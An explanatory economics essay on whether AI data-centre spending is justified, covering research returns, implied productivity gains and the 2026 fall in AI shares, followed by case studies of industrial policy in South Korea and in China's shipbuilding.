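The argument that companies invest too little is that inventors usually keep only a small share of the benefits they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the ideas, prices fell, and most of the value went to consumers. At that rate, the inventor of something worth $1 billion to society might keep $22 million. A company would then refuse to spend $50 million developing it, even though society would gain twenty times that amount.

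Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the total return in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They imagined a country that stops all research for one year. It saves the cost of the research once, but its productivity is permanently lower than it would have been. In their basic case, research costs 2.7% of GDP a year and produces productivity growth of 1.8%. Losing 1.8% of GDP every year forever is equivalent, at an interest rate of 5%, to losing 36% of one year's GDP today:

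**(1.8% ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2.7% ≈ 13**

Jones and Summers calculated that each dollar of research brings about $13 of benefits. This average includes the cost of failed research and of work duplicated when inventors race each other. They then allowed for delays and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use. Even under very conservative assumptions, they found it hard to get the return below $4 per dollar.

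Neither result carries over directly to data centres. Everyone can use an idea at once and it never wears out, whereas a server can do only a limited amount of work and lasts about six years. If the gains in the basic case lasted six years instead of forever, the return would be about $3.40 instead of $13. A rival can copy a method for free but has to rent or buy a server, so the owner of a data centre keeps more of the value than an inventor does. Jones and Summers also calculated an average return across all research. The return on an extra dollar could be much lower during a boom, when companies have already funded the best projects.

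But AI companies also use some of the chips in their data centres to train new models and test ideas, and rivals can learn from the results. Suppose a fifth of a $10 billion data centre's capacity goes to research that returns $5 per dollar, while the rest only covers its cost. The total benefit is $18 billion. If half of that research merely repeats a rival's work and has no value, the benefit falls to $13 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The benefit would be much lower if the race also left many of the other servers idle.

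Companies may therefore be spending too little on research that everyone can use and too much on servers meant to outdo their rivals. If so, a subsidy for all data centre equipment, such as a sales tax exemption, is a poor remedy because it pays for the duplicated servers as well as the research.

Users can also gain a lot from AI even if the companies lose money. DeLong, who describes himself as an optimist, expects users' gains to rise quickly as AI becomes cheap and widely available. If a company spends $10 billion on AI and recovers only $6 billion from customers, its shareholders lose $4 billion. Society still gains overall if customers get more than $4 billion of value beyond what they paid.

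### What the spending implies

Another approach is to ask how useful AI would have to be to justify the spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which totalled $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of equipment.

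In their model, a technology that makes the AI sector m times as productive also makes it worth owning m times as much capital. Over four years the companies must replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it by a factor of m, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock. The total cost is:

**$620 billion × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)**

Wachter and Wachter put spending in 2024–2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. The investment would lose money if AI raised the sector's productivity by less than that. The total includes their estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If 2027 spending only matched their 2026 figure of $755 billion, m would be about 2.4.

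They also considered whether every company is investing as if it will be the only survivor. If so, one should apply the calculation to each company separately.

| Company | Spending in 2022 | Spending in 2024–2027 | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 times |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 times |
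| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 times |
| All five | $155 billion | $2,452 billion | 2.7 times |

Even Amazon, at the bottom of the range, would need its productivity to double. Its 2022 figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and removing them would reduce the starting stock of AI equipment and raise the implied multiple.

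Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single 2.7-fold rise would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, and that two more rises of the same size would bring the total to 58 points. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on which work tasks AI could perform, that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years.

These figures show what managers would have to believe, and managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a bubble or a race could produce the same spending without the productivity. Their method assumes that the companies are not destroying value overall, so it can't test whether they are. It is more useful as a standard for judging results. In the model, the AI sector's annual output rises from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027.

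### Productivity and revenue so far

American productivity has grown faster since the AI boom began, but the timing may be a coincidence. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the economist Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes that output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. Most of the change came from slower growth in hours worked, while output grew at about its old pace. Luck thinks employers kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and later let their workforces shrink.

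The differences between industries fit Luck's explanation, since those that had kept the most surplus workers later saw the biggest slowdown in hours. He also tested six measures of how exposed each industry was to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. In the internet boom, by contrast, output itself accelerated from the first year, growing by about 5% a year in 1995–2000 compared with the usual 3%.

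More encouragingly, the BIS found that productivity grew faster in American sectors more exposed to AI in the year to the third quarter of 2025, though employment there grew more slowly. This finding and Luck's may both be right, because Luck's detailed productivity figures for industries end in 2024, before most of the period the BIS analysed and before the much more capable models of 2026. However, the BIS comparison accounts only for each sector's starting level and its exposure to AI, so something else that helped technology-intensive sectors could explain the result.

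Studies of individual tasks show much larger effects, typically finding that AI saves workers 20–50% of their time on a task, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. These savings may not show up in national statistics. If an employee spends a tenth of the week writing reports and AI cuts that time by 40%, the employee saves 4% of the week. The employer gains only if the employee does something useful with the time saved.

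Mistaking a temporary rise in productivity for a lasting one could be expensive for the government. The Congressional Budget Office first included an AI effect in its forecasts in February 2026. Luck calculates that if the part of the recent acceleration in productivity that came from a fall in hours worked reverses completely, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast.

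Revenue is growing much faster than measured productivity, but most of the visible revenue goes to suppliers. Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double a year earlier. At that rate, its annual revenue is over four times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The companies building data centres pay Nvidia this money and still have to recover it from people who use AI. Cloud customers provide some of it. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon may also earn more by adding AI to their existing products, although *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on the risks of over-investment, describes this as far from certain.

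Some of the revenue also circulates among the companies. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker records $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. The BIS finds that such arrangements account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. A supplier may have good reason to invest in a growing customer, but these arrangements make sales a weaker sign of demand.

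The evidence so far shows strong demand for AI and clear savings on particular tasks, but not yet gains across the economy on the scale that the spending implies.

### When a bubble can be useful

Investors can lose money on a boom that makes a country richer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how this could happen with AI. In its model, the economy can settle in one of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If it starts in the first state and investors are sensible, it stays there. If investors become too optimistic for a time, share prices rise and companies invest more, which pushes up interest rates.

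AI capital does work that people used to do, so a growing share of income goes to its owners, who save more of their income than workers do. Once there is enough AI capital, these extra savings lower interest rates and make the larger capital stock worth maintaining. Share prices can then fall without undoing the investment, and the investors who overpaid bear the losses. Wages end up higher than before, though workers get a smaller share of total income.

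In the model, if investors lose confidence before companies have installed enough capital, the economy returns to where it started. Nobody knows how much capital would be enough in a real economy, or whether such a threshold exists, so governments cannot use the model to decide when a bubble is worth tolerating.

How quickly the equipment wears out also matters. In his May 2026 draft, Caballero showed that either faster obsolescence or higher borrowing costs can eliminate the high-capital state. If a quarter of a $1 trillion stock of servers wears out each year, companies must spend $250 billion a year to maintain it. A railway network of the same value that lost 2.5% a year would need $25 billion.

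### What earlier booms left behind

The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each of the earlier booms began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and ended in a recession. But the railway tracks and internet cables stayed in use long after the original investors had lost their money.

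Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in Arab News that AI investment will leave less behind than telecoms investment did in the 1990s. Optical fibre from that decade still carries traffic because companies could replace the electronics at each end and leave the cable in the ground, whereas AI chips become obsolete within years. Kshirsagar and Chen add that the telecoms bust of 2001 helped new competitors, who bought long-lived networks at very low prices. They think AI chips age too quickly for that to happen again.

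After six years, the equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would be worth almost nothing. If the $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure last forty years and lose value evenly, they would still be worth $2.2 billion, or 27% of the total investment. Railway track with the same forty-year life would retain 85% of its value.

Kshirsagar and Chen's argument is probably slightly overstated, because cheap second-hand chips could still help newcomers for a few years. At Carpinelli and colleagues' prices, a new rack costs $0.95 million a year over six years, including $0.2 million a year in running costs but excluding interest. A start-up or university that bought a three-year-old rack from a bankrupt owner for $0.9 million would pay about $0.5 million a year over its remaining three years. The saving would be smaller if newer chips did much more work for the same electricity.

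An AI boom would also leave behind trained models, software and people who know how to build them. This knowledge does not wear out, although a particular model soon becomes outdated. The high social returns to research are most likely to apply to this part of the investment. But the knowledge could be lost if a bankrupt company kept its methods secret and nobody bought them.

### The fall in AI shares

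In autumn 2026 investors became much less willing to pay for future AI profits. On 5 November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, entered a correction (a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak). Later that month it fell another 10% in its worst week since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. By 1 December the S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost all its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

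Investors had several reasons to sell. Interest rates were rising, with the yield on ten-year government bonds near 5%, and Anthropic's stock market debut tested how much investors would pay for an AI developer. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the worst week despite its strong results, partly because its chief executive had resigned, though the board reinstated him the following Monday. On 4 December they fell another 7% as investors asked whether AI sales could cover the cost of infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

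Croucher interprets the fall as a judgement on how companies finance AI rather than on the technology. This is plausible, because a profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth $51 today if investors require a return of 7% a year, but $46, or 9% less, if they require 8%. Its value can therefore fall even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. But investors may have lowered their profit forecasts too, and it is impossible to separate the two effects using share prices alone.

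Share prices also don't measure what society gains. If competition forced AI companies to halve their prices, their shares would fall, but their customers would be better off. The $4 trillion was a fall in the value of claims on future profits, and no data centres disappeared.

The fall can still hurt people who never invested in AI. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that household spending changes by about 2 cents for each dollar change in share wealth, a little below McKay's estimate of 3 cents. At that rate, a lasting loss of $4 trillion would reduce consumption by $80 billion, about a quarter of a percent of GDP. Bivens estimates that even a $10 trillion loss would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The damage would be greater if companies also defaulted on their debts.

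If the fall makes money harder to raise, some companies will cancel projects. Society would gain if they cancelled duplicated capacity, but lose if they stopped research that others could have used. Lenders have little reason to distinguish between the two, since they care mainly about whether the borrower can repay.

### Private failures and public ones

Krugman thinks people apply a double standard to bad investments, treating a failed public project as proof that governments cannot do anything right but dismissing private failures, such as Meta's metaverse, as unimportant.

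Dean Baker argues in *Did Mark Zuckerberg Throw $77 Billion of Our Money into the Toilet?* that the public lost from Meta's spending on the metaverse, as well as its investors. Private losses are usually said to fall on people who chose the risk, and Baker accepts that Meta's investors paid for the metaverse. But Meta also employed software engineers who could have made something more useful, and it used computers, electricity and office space that others could have had. He suggests that some of the resources that went into offices might have built affordable housing near San Francisco.

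Baker is right that private money does not make the opportunity cost smaller. But the loss may have been less than $77 billion, because some of that money was profit for suppliers and some of the engineers learned skills they could use elsewhere.

It still matters who pays, because a shareholder who disliked Meta's spending on the metaverse could sell, while a taxpayer who dislikes a state project has to keep paying for it. People who risk their own money also have a stronger reason to stop funding a failing project. Meta did eventually cut back, but only after about five years, and its shareholders could not have forced it to stop sooner because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Selling shares passed the risk to the buyers but did not recover the time engineers had spent on the project.

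Private losses also affect people who never agreed to bear them. A company can deduct a failed project's costs from its other profits, so at a tax rate of 21%, $77 billion of deductible spending would reduce Meta's tax bill by about $16 billion. The government would also have taxed the profits if the project had succeeded. Losses on AI could spread further because so much of the money is borrowed. The BIS warns that defaults could affect banks and insurers through their links to private credit funds, and small firms unconnected to AI could then find it harder to borrow.

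The reply to Krugman is therefore stronger for a company that spends its own profits, as Meta did on the metaverse, than for one that borrows from insurers and pension funds. A single failure also cannot show whether companies or governments invest better. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses. Anyone who judged them only by their failures would conclude that they should never invest, and would conclude the same about any government that took comparable risks.

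## The case for and against state-directed industrialisation

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift an economy towards chosen industries. Its supporters argue that companies neglect some industries that would benefit a country, because too much of the gain would go to others. But state programmes also have an opportunity cost.

Even governments that dislike industrial policy have used it. Ronald Reagan protected American steel and motorcycle makers from imports, and Augusto Pinochet, Chile's free-market dictator, subsidised forestry. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), who cite both examples in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, consider the economic case for industrial policy strong and the main objections practical: that governments know too little, and that powerful firms turn programmes to their own benefit.

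### Four arguments and their objections

A firm that tries something new often produces knowledge that its rivals can use for free. Suppose it costs $10 million to find out whether a country can farm salmon, with a one-in-five chance of success. Success would be worth $100 million to the country, but imitators would arrive so quickly that the pioneer would keep only $20 million. The country's expected benefit is $20 million, twice the cost, while the pioneer's is $4 million, so nobody tries. A subsidy of just over $6 million would make the attempt worthwhile for a firm. Juhász and colleagues describe a real case. Many of the first French mills to spin cotton by machine laid out their factory floors badly, and later mills benefited from their mistakes.

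But officials can rarely observe such spillovers, and any firm that wants a subsidy can claim to produce them. Juhász and colleagues reply that a government does not need to choose successful projects consistently if it can stop supporting the ones that fail. Four projects backed by Fundación Chile, above all salmon farming, reportedly paid for all its other ventures. The US Department of Energy lost heavily on Solyndra, a solar cell maker, but similar support helped Tesla avoid failure. The interest on Tesla's loan could not cover the loss on Solyndra, so this defence depends on what everyone else gained from Tesla.

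Some industries are profitable only if others exist. A steel mill might earn $50 million a year if a shipyard opens nearby and lose $80 million if it does not, while the shipyard depends on the mill in the same way. Each investor waits for the other, and neither builds. The government could promise to cover both investors' losses. If that persuades both to build, neither loses money and the government pays nothing. Trade weakens this argument, since a shipyard can often import steel. The argument applies better to things that are hard to import, such as ports, electricity and trained workers. Governments provide many of these anyway, and have to make choices such as whether to build a new port near a copper mine or a steelworks.

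Officials who coordinate investment have to work closely with a few large firms, which gives those firms a chance to turn the programme to their own advantage. Suppose a tariff costs each of 50 million households $10 a year and splits the $500 million equally among three companies. Each company gains about $167 million a year and will lobby hard to keep the tariff, while few households will campaign against it to save $10, so the tariff can survive long after its original purpose has gone.

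Learning by doing, the fall in unit cost as production accumulates, is the classic reason to protect a new industry. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. If it starts at $150 when the world price is $100, its cost falls to $120 after one doubling and $96 after two. It can then compete if foreign rivals have not cut their own costs by then. But if the firm keeps the benefit of what it learns, its owners have good reason to fund the early losses themselves. The case for public money is stronger if rivals also learn from the firm, or if its owners cannot borrow.

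The danger is that the factory never becomes competitive and the state keeps paying for it. Suppose a government has spent $1 billion on a plant that needs another $300 million to open and will then earn $400 million in today's money. The government can't recover the $1 billion, so it makes sense to spend the $300 million. But it ends up spending $1.3 billion to earn $400 million, and managers who expected the rescue had little reason to control costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation that a funder will cover losses a soft budget constraint. It weakens the pressure to improve a project or stop it.

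Private lenders may avoid projects that take decades to pay off, especially in countries with weak banks. A state can wait longer and usually borrows at a lower interest rate. However, lenders accept that lower rate largely because taxpayers will repay them even if the project fails. Taxpayers therefore carry a risk that a private lender would have charged for.

Supporting some industries may also harm others. Cheap loans for favoured firms can leave less credit for everyone else, and protection raises prices for firms that buy the protected product. A 2016 cross-country study by the economist Bruce Blonigen, cited by Juhász and colleagues, found that steel policies in developing countries hurt the exports of industries that use steel.

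### The Mill-Bastable test

An infant industry is one that cannot yet compete but might do so after a period of support. The standard test for whether to support one comes from two nineteenth-century economists. John Stuart Mill required that the industry eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable added that its later gains must exceed the cost of the support:

**present value of later gains > present value of support**

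Suppose supporting an industry costs a country $2 billion a year for 10 years, after which the industry needs no help and brings gains of $3 billion a year for 20 years. The industry meets Mill's condition because it can eventually survive without support. The gains total $60 billion against a cost of $20 billion, but they come later. Whether the industry also meets Bastable's condition, that the gains outweigh the cost of support, therefore depends on the discount rate, which should reflect what the money could have earned elsewhere.

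| Discount rate | Present value of support | Present value of gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15.4 billion | $23.0 billion | Passes |
| 10% | $12.3 billion | $9.8 billion | Fails |

The programme breaks even at a rate of just over 8%. A country with many better uses for its money should turn the programme down, even though the industry would succeed.

Delay can also turn a programme's net gain into a net loss. If the industry needs support for 15 years instead of 10, the cost at a 5% discount rate rises to $20.8 billion and the value of the gains falls to $18.0 billion.

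The test is harder to pass when success is uncertain. With a 50% chance that the industry never becomes competitive, the expected gains at a 5% discount rate are only $11.5 billion, less than the $15.4 billion cost. But if the government can recognise a failure after three years and stop paying, a failure costs $5.4 billion. The expected cost then falls to $10.4 billion and the programme passes, so the ability to stop matters as much here as choosing well at the start.

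An industry that passes the test may still not need public money. If its owners would receive the whole $3 billion a year, private investors could fund the early losses and earn a return of just over 8%. The state has a reason to intervene only if much of the gain goes to others, or if investors cannot or will not lend for that long.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Checking whether subsidised industries grow faster than others cannot settle the argument, because governments do not choose industries at random. Some support industries that are already failing, and others support industries that would have succeeded anyway. The table gives three imaginary cases.

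| What the government did | Favoured industry's growth without help | Its growth with help | Growth of other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a struggling industry | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Protected its friends from competition | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Backed an industry that was already rising | 9% | 9% | 6% |

Nobody can observe how fast an industry would have grown without state support, so very different policies can produce the same growth figures. For example, a supported industry might grow by 5% while other industries grow by 6%. The government may have helped a struggling industry that would otherwise have grown by 3%, or protected its friends in an industry that would otherwise have grown by 6%. Support added two percentage points to growth in the first case and cost one in the second, but the observed figures are identical. In a third case, the government backs an industry that was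 already rising, and the policy looks successful even though it added nothing.

Early studies of Japan and South Korea often found that industries that received more support performed worse, and many economists concluded that the support had failed. Juhász and colleagues show with a simple model that a government acting entirely in the public interest could produce the same pattern, because it would give the most help to industries with the worst problems. Japan did spend heavily on declining industries.

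Assigning subsidies by lottery would not settle the question either, because both sides could argue that the result doesn't apply to real programmes. Sceptics could say that real governments choose according to politics, even if random subsidies worked, and supporters could respond to a failure by saying that nobody proposes choosing at random.

Economists have studied historical accidents that resembled protection. Napoleon's blockade of Britain sheltered some French regions from British cotton more than others, and the better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning and kept their lead after the blockade ended. In the late nineteenth century, North American shipbuilders sheltered from British rivals switched from wood to metal, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad. Protection can therefore help an industry adopt a new technology without making it competitive.

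### South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive

In 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began promoting steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It feared that American troops would leave while North Korea was building up its forces, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were sceptical. In 1969 the World Bank had helped to block an early steel mill because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning the country would do better to make other things and buy steel with the proceeds.

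*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes how the government steered money to these industries. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, with interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Favoured firms also received tax breaks and exemptions from import duties. The drive ended in 1979, when Park was assassinated and his successors dismantled most of the support.

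Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Output in the two groups had followed similar paths before 1973, so the untargeted industries are a reasonable guide to what would have happened without the drive. After 1973, relative to the others, the targeted industries' output rose by about 128%, their output per worker rose by 17%, and their prices fell by about 10%. The gains lasted into the 1980s, and industries that bought from the targeted ones also expanded.

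Much of the extra output came from using more resources. Employment in the targeted industries rose by 64% and investment by 81% relative to the other industries. Total factor productivity, which measures output for a given amount of labour and capital, was only 0–6% higher at plants in the targeted industries in the early 1980s. The opportunity cost therefore depends on where the workers and capital came from.

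Lane found no sign that investment in other industries fell, but his comparison cannot rule out that those industries would have grown faster without the drive. Borrowing from abroad probably reduced the amount of investment the drive displaced.

Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, studied Korean firms' foreign borrowing. The government decided which firms could borrow abroad and guaranteed their loans, so those firms paid real interest of only about 1% a year. Firms that relied on Korea's unofficial lenders paid 30–40% when inflation averaged 14.5%. Choi and Levchenko collected the loan contracts from the national archives, including 369 with manufacturers in 1973–79. They compared firms in targeted industries with firms in other industries, inside and outside the south-eastern regions where the government built industrial complexes.

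The loans had effects for decades. A firm that had received twice as much credit grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster from 1982 to 2009, after the subsidies had ended. Using a model of the whole economy, Choi and Levchenko estimated that Koreans' welfare (the value of what they could consume, then and later) would have been 2.6–3.9% lower without the drive. Most of the benefit came from learning by doing. In the model, a firm that produced 10% more during the drive became nearly 5% more productive later.

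These welfare figures are much less certain than the growth of the targeted firms. Allowing for statistical error, the benefit could be from zero to about 8%. *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, gives 22–31%. That is roughly eight times the current estimate, so the result depends heavily on how one models the economy.

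The same summary reports a less favourable study by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin. Individual plants in the targeted industries and regions became more productive, but their combined total factor productivity did not rise, because too many resources went to the less productive plants. Without this extra misallocation, combined productivity would have been 40% higher in 1980. Kim, Lee and Shin suggest that the chaebols, Korea's mostly family-owned conglomerates, received more than their share of the support.

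Choi and Levchenko's model allows for misallocation caused by the loans and still finds a net benefit. The results are compatible if the waste came early and the gains from learning came later, since Kim, Lee and Shin's data end in 1987. The drive therefore probably passed the Mill-Bastable test, though it would fail under some reasonable assumptions. The central bank also set up a special fund in 1981 to bail out some of the subsidised firms after the second oil crisis.

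### China's shipyards

China made shipbuilding a national priority in 2006, aiming to become the world's largest shipbuilder, and succeeded within a few years. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates that subsidies to the industry cost $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, equal to nearly half of its revenue in those years. About 70% helped new shipyards to open, for example with cheap land. The rest lowered the cost of building ships or of investing in existing yards.

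China does not publish these subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from shipyards' behaviour. If shipyards suddenly acted as though building a ship had become cheaper, and nothing else in the data explained it, the researchers treated the apparent drop in cost as a subsidy. This method could mistake other savings for government support. They then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

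China's share of the world shipbuilding market rose by more than 40%. About 70% of its extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built, and the other 30% added to the world total. Chinese shipyards gained about $22 billion in gross profit over the period, while their Japanese and Korean rivals lost about $21 billion. Governments can therefore compete for the same customers, much as AI companies do.

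Over the long run, each $100 of subsidy raised Chinese shipyards' profits by only $18. If the government had given them the money and they had changed nothing, their profits would have risen by $100. Most of the other $82 was spent on opening and running inefficient yards or went to shipowners through lower prices. Few of those shipowners were Chinese, and including their gains raises the return to only $24.

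Barwick and colleagues also simulated other ways of designing the programme.

| Design | Profit gained per $100 of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All subsidies together, as China used them | $18 |
| Subsidies for new shipyards only | $32 |
| Subsidies for production only | $50 |
| Subsidies for investment only | $74 |
| Production and investment, during the 2006–08 boom | $38 |
| Production and investment, during the 2009–13 slump | $70 |
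| Production and investment, permanent | $47 |
| Production and investment, temporary | $55 |
| Production and investment, temporary and for efficient firms only | $75 |

China's shipbuilding subsidies did more good in the slump because shipyards had idle capacity. In the boom, expansion required more expensive resources and attracted weaker firms. Yet China spent 90% of the money in the boom years. Temporary programmes worked best when they lasted three to five years, because shorter ones gave firms too little time to build up capital.

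In 2013 the government began to limit support to a "White List" of approved shipyards. Barwick and colleagues found that supporting only the 56 most profitable firms would have returned $71, compared with $37 from supporting all of them. They could study 56 of the firms on the government's list, which favoured state-owned companies, and only 31 of those were among the 56 most profitable. The government was right to concentrate its support but chose many of the wrong firms, either because it lacked information or because some firms had influence.

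None of the designs returned $100, so only benefits outside the industry could justify the programme. Barwick and colleagues found no learning by doing, probably because the technology for most of these ships was decades old. They also found little benefit to steelmakers or employment. The most promising benefit was cheaper shipping, which they estimate raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, compared with average subsidies of $11.3 billion. China's gain from that trade is much smaller than $144 billion, since it must produce the exports and pay for the imports. It would have to gain about 8 cents on each extra dollar of trade to cover the subsidies, and nobody has established whether it did. The programme may also have helped China to build warships.

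### The cost of China's industrial policy

Shipbuilding was a small part of China's industrial policy. *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), uses the accounts of listed companies and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries. The total is about 4% of GDP a year, slightly above the share that Van Nieuwerburgh expects Americans to invest in AI data centres. But much of the 4% is a transfer from the state to firms rather than resources used up.

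Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated the economic loss by modelling how these policies moved labour and capital between firms. Subsidies led some firms to produce too much, while trade barriers and regulations led others to produce too little. Together, the policies lowered China's total factor productivity by about 1.2%, which is worth around $230 billion a year in an economy of roughly $19 trillion.

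The 1.2% includes only the loss from misallocated resources. If the same policies helped firms to learn or to develop technology that others could use, those gains would offset some of the loss and might exceed it. Korea's experience suggests that the gains could be that large, but the evidence from the shipyards casts doubt on this, so the balance probably differs between industries.

Some of the waste comes from local governments copying one another. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, reports that firms in cities that imitated other cities' policies had lower revenue, profits and productivity. These cities were also less likely to adapt the policies to local conditions. The IMF economists in NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy* also warn of duplication when local governments all subsidise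 the same national priorities.

The Cato Institute's *Chinese industrial policy anchor not engine* argues that industrial policy typically produces far more losers than winners and that failures greatly outnumber successes in Chinese aircraft and semiconductors. Counting failures is an unfair way to judge venture capitalists, and it is equally unfair to governments only if they stop funding the losers.

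The IMF economists' findings support the Fund's advice that China should scale back its industrial policy, but the government is expanding it. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, state intervention now extends from raw materials to services and the newest technologies.

### Export targets and the withdrawal of support

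Several scholars who credit the state with East Asia's growth stress the conditions attached to government support. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the political economist Alice Amsden argued that South Korea gave firms subsidies in exchange for results, especially exports, and penalised those that fell short. Dani Rodrik has contrasted this with Latin America, where governments also protected new industries but had no effective way to drop firms that failed to improve.

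Exports are a useful measure of industrial success because a country's tariffs don't protect its firms abroad. At home, a tariff can let a firm look successful by charging $150 for a machine that would sell for $100 abroad. The Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* recounts that South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, announced a target of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s. His government also wanted heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980, a share it passed in 1983.

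Exports can be a misleading measure of success if the state subsidises them. China exported more than 80% of the ships it built, yet its shipbuilding subsidies earned a poor return. An export target is a better test when state support per unit is small or falling, because a firm then has to cut its costs to keep selling.

Officials also have to know enough about firms to set sensible targets without becoming their allies. The sociologist Peter Evans called this combination "embedded autonomy". He thought officials needed ties to business to get information and independence to avoid capture. Such a civil service is difficult to create on demand. Lane notes that the military threat also helped Park's government resist lobbying, but few governments would want to reproduce that threat or Park's dictatorship.

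In *Governing the Market* (1990), Robert Wade distinguished between a state that leads the market and one that follows it by backing investments firms would have made anyway. Sceptics think East Asian governments mostly followed, or did harm when they led. Before 1973, South Korea gave export incentives to all industries on much the same terms, and exporters faced something close to free trade. Hong Kong grew rich with far less direction from the state. The economist Jungho Yoo argued in 1990 that South Korea's heavy industry drive may have made its exports perform worse than those of similar economies.

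The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without state direction. Korea might have moved into heavy industry anyway as its workers became more skilled and its savings grew. Lane tested this by comparing Korea with countries at a similar level of development, and found that Korea's targeted products were 11–13 percentage points more likely to achieve a comparative advantage after 1972. Ordinary development is therefore unlikely to explain all of the change. This does not show that Koreans were better off, since the same resources might have produced more in other industries.

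The way Korea's drive ended also complicates its use as a model. Supporters praise temporary help, but the drive had no planned end date and stopped because of an assassination and a change of policy. Sceptics can attribute some of the later success to the liberalisation that followed. Supporters can answer that liberalisation alone would not explain why the targeted industries did so much better than the others.

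Recent research is more favourable to industrial policy than older studies. Juhász and colleagues conclude that it has often moved resources in the intended direction, sometimes with large and lasting effects, and that economists should now ask how governments should do it instead of whether they should. Their review is sympathetic to industrial policy, and one of its three authors, Lane, wrote the main study of Korea's targeted industries. But they acknowledge that the Korean drive was almost certainly unusually effective and that studies of historical accidents offer little practical guidance. They also report that American research spending during the Second World War had lasting local effects only in the 5% of places that had been most innovative beforehand.

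Governments can also move resources more easily than they can make a country richer. In "The Textbook Case for Industrial Policy", Dominick Bartelme, Arnaud Costinot, Dave Donaldson and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare found that many industries become more productive as they grow, as the standard argument for subsidies assumes. But even well-chosen subsidies produced only modest gains in their model, because demand for most products does not rise much when prices fall, which limits how far a subsidy can expand an industry. According to MIT's *Miracle, or marginal gain?*, the researchers do not deny that some countries succeeded, but they doubt that the textbook argument fully explains why. If they are right, a government that copies Korea's subsidies without knowing what else made them work should expect a much smaller benefit.

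## State programmes to build car industries

Governments that want to industrialise have often promoted car manufacturing. A car contains thousands of parts, so a successful carmaker brings work to makers of steel, glass, rubber and electronics. It also trains engineers whom other firms can hire, and it earns foreign currency if it exports. In *Industrialisation through State-MNC Partnership*, a study of Malaysia's national car, Athukorala (2014) says so many countries have targeted the industry because they hope for these benefits.

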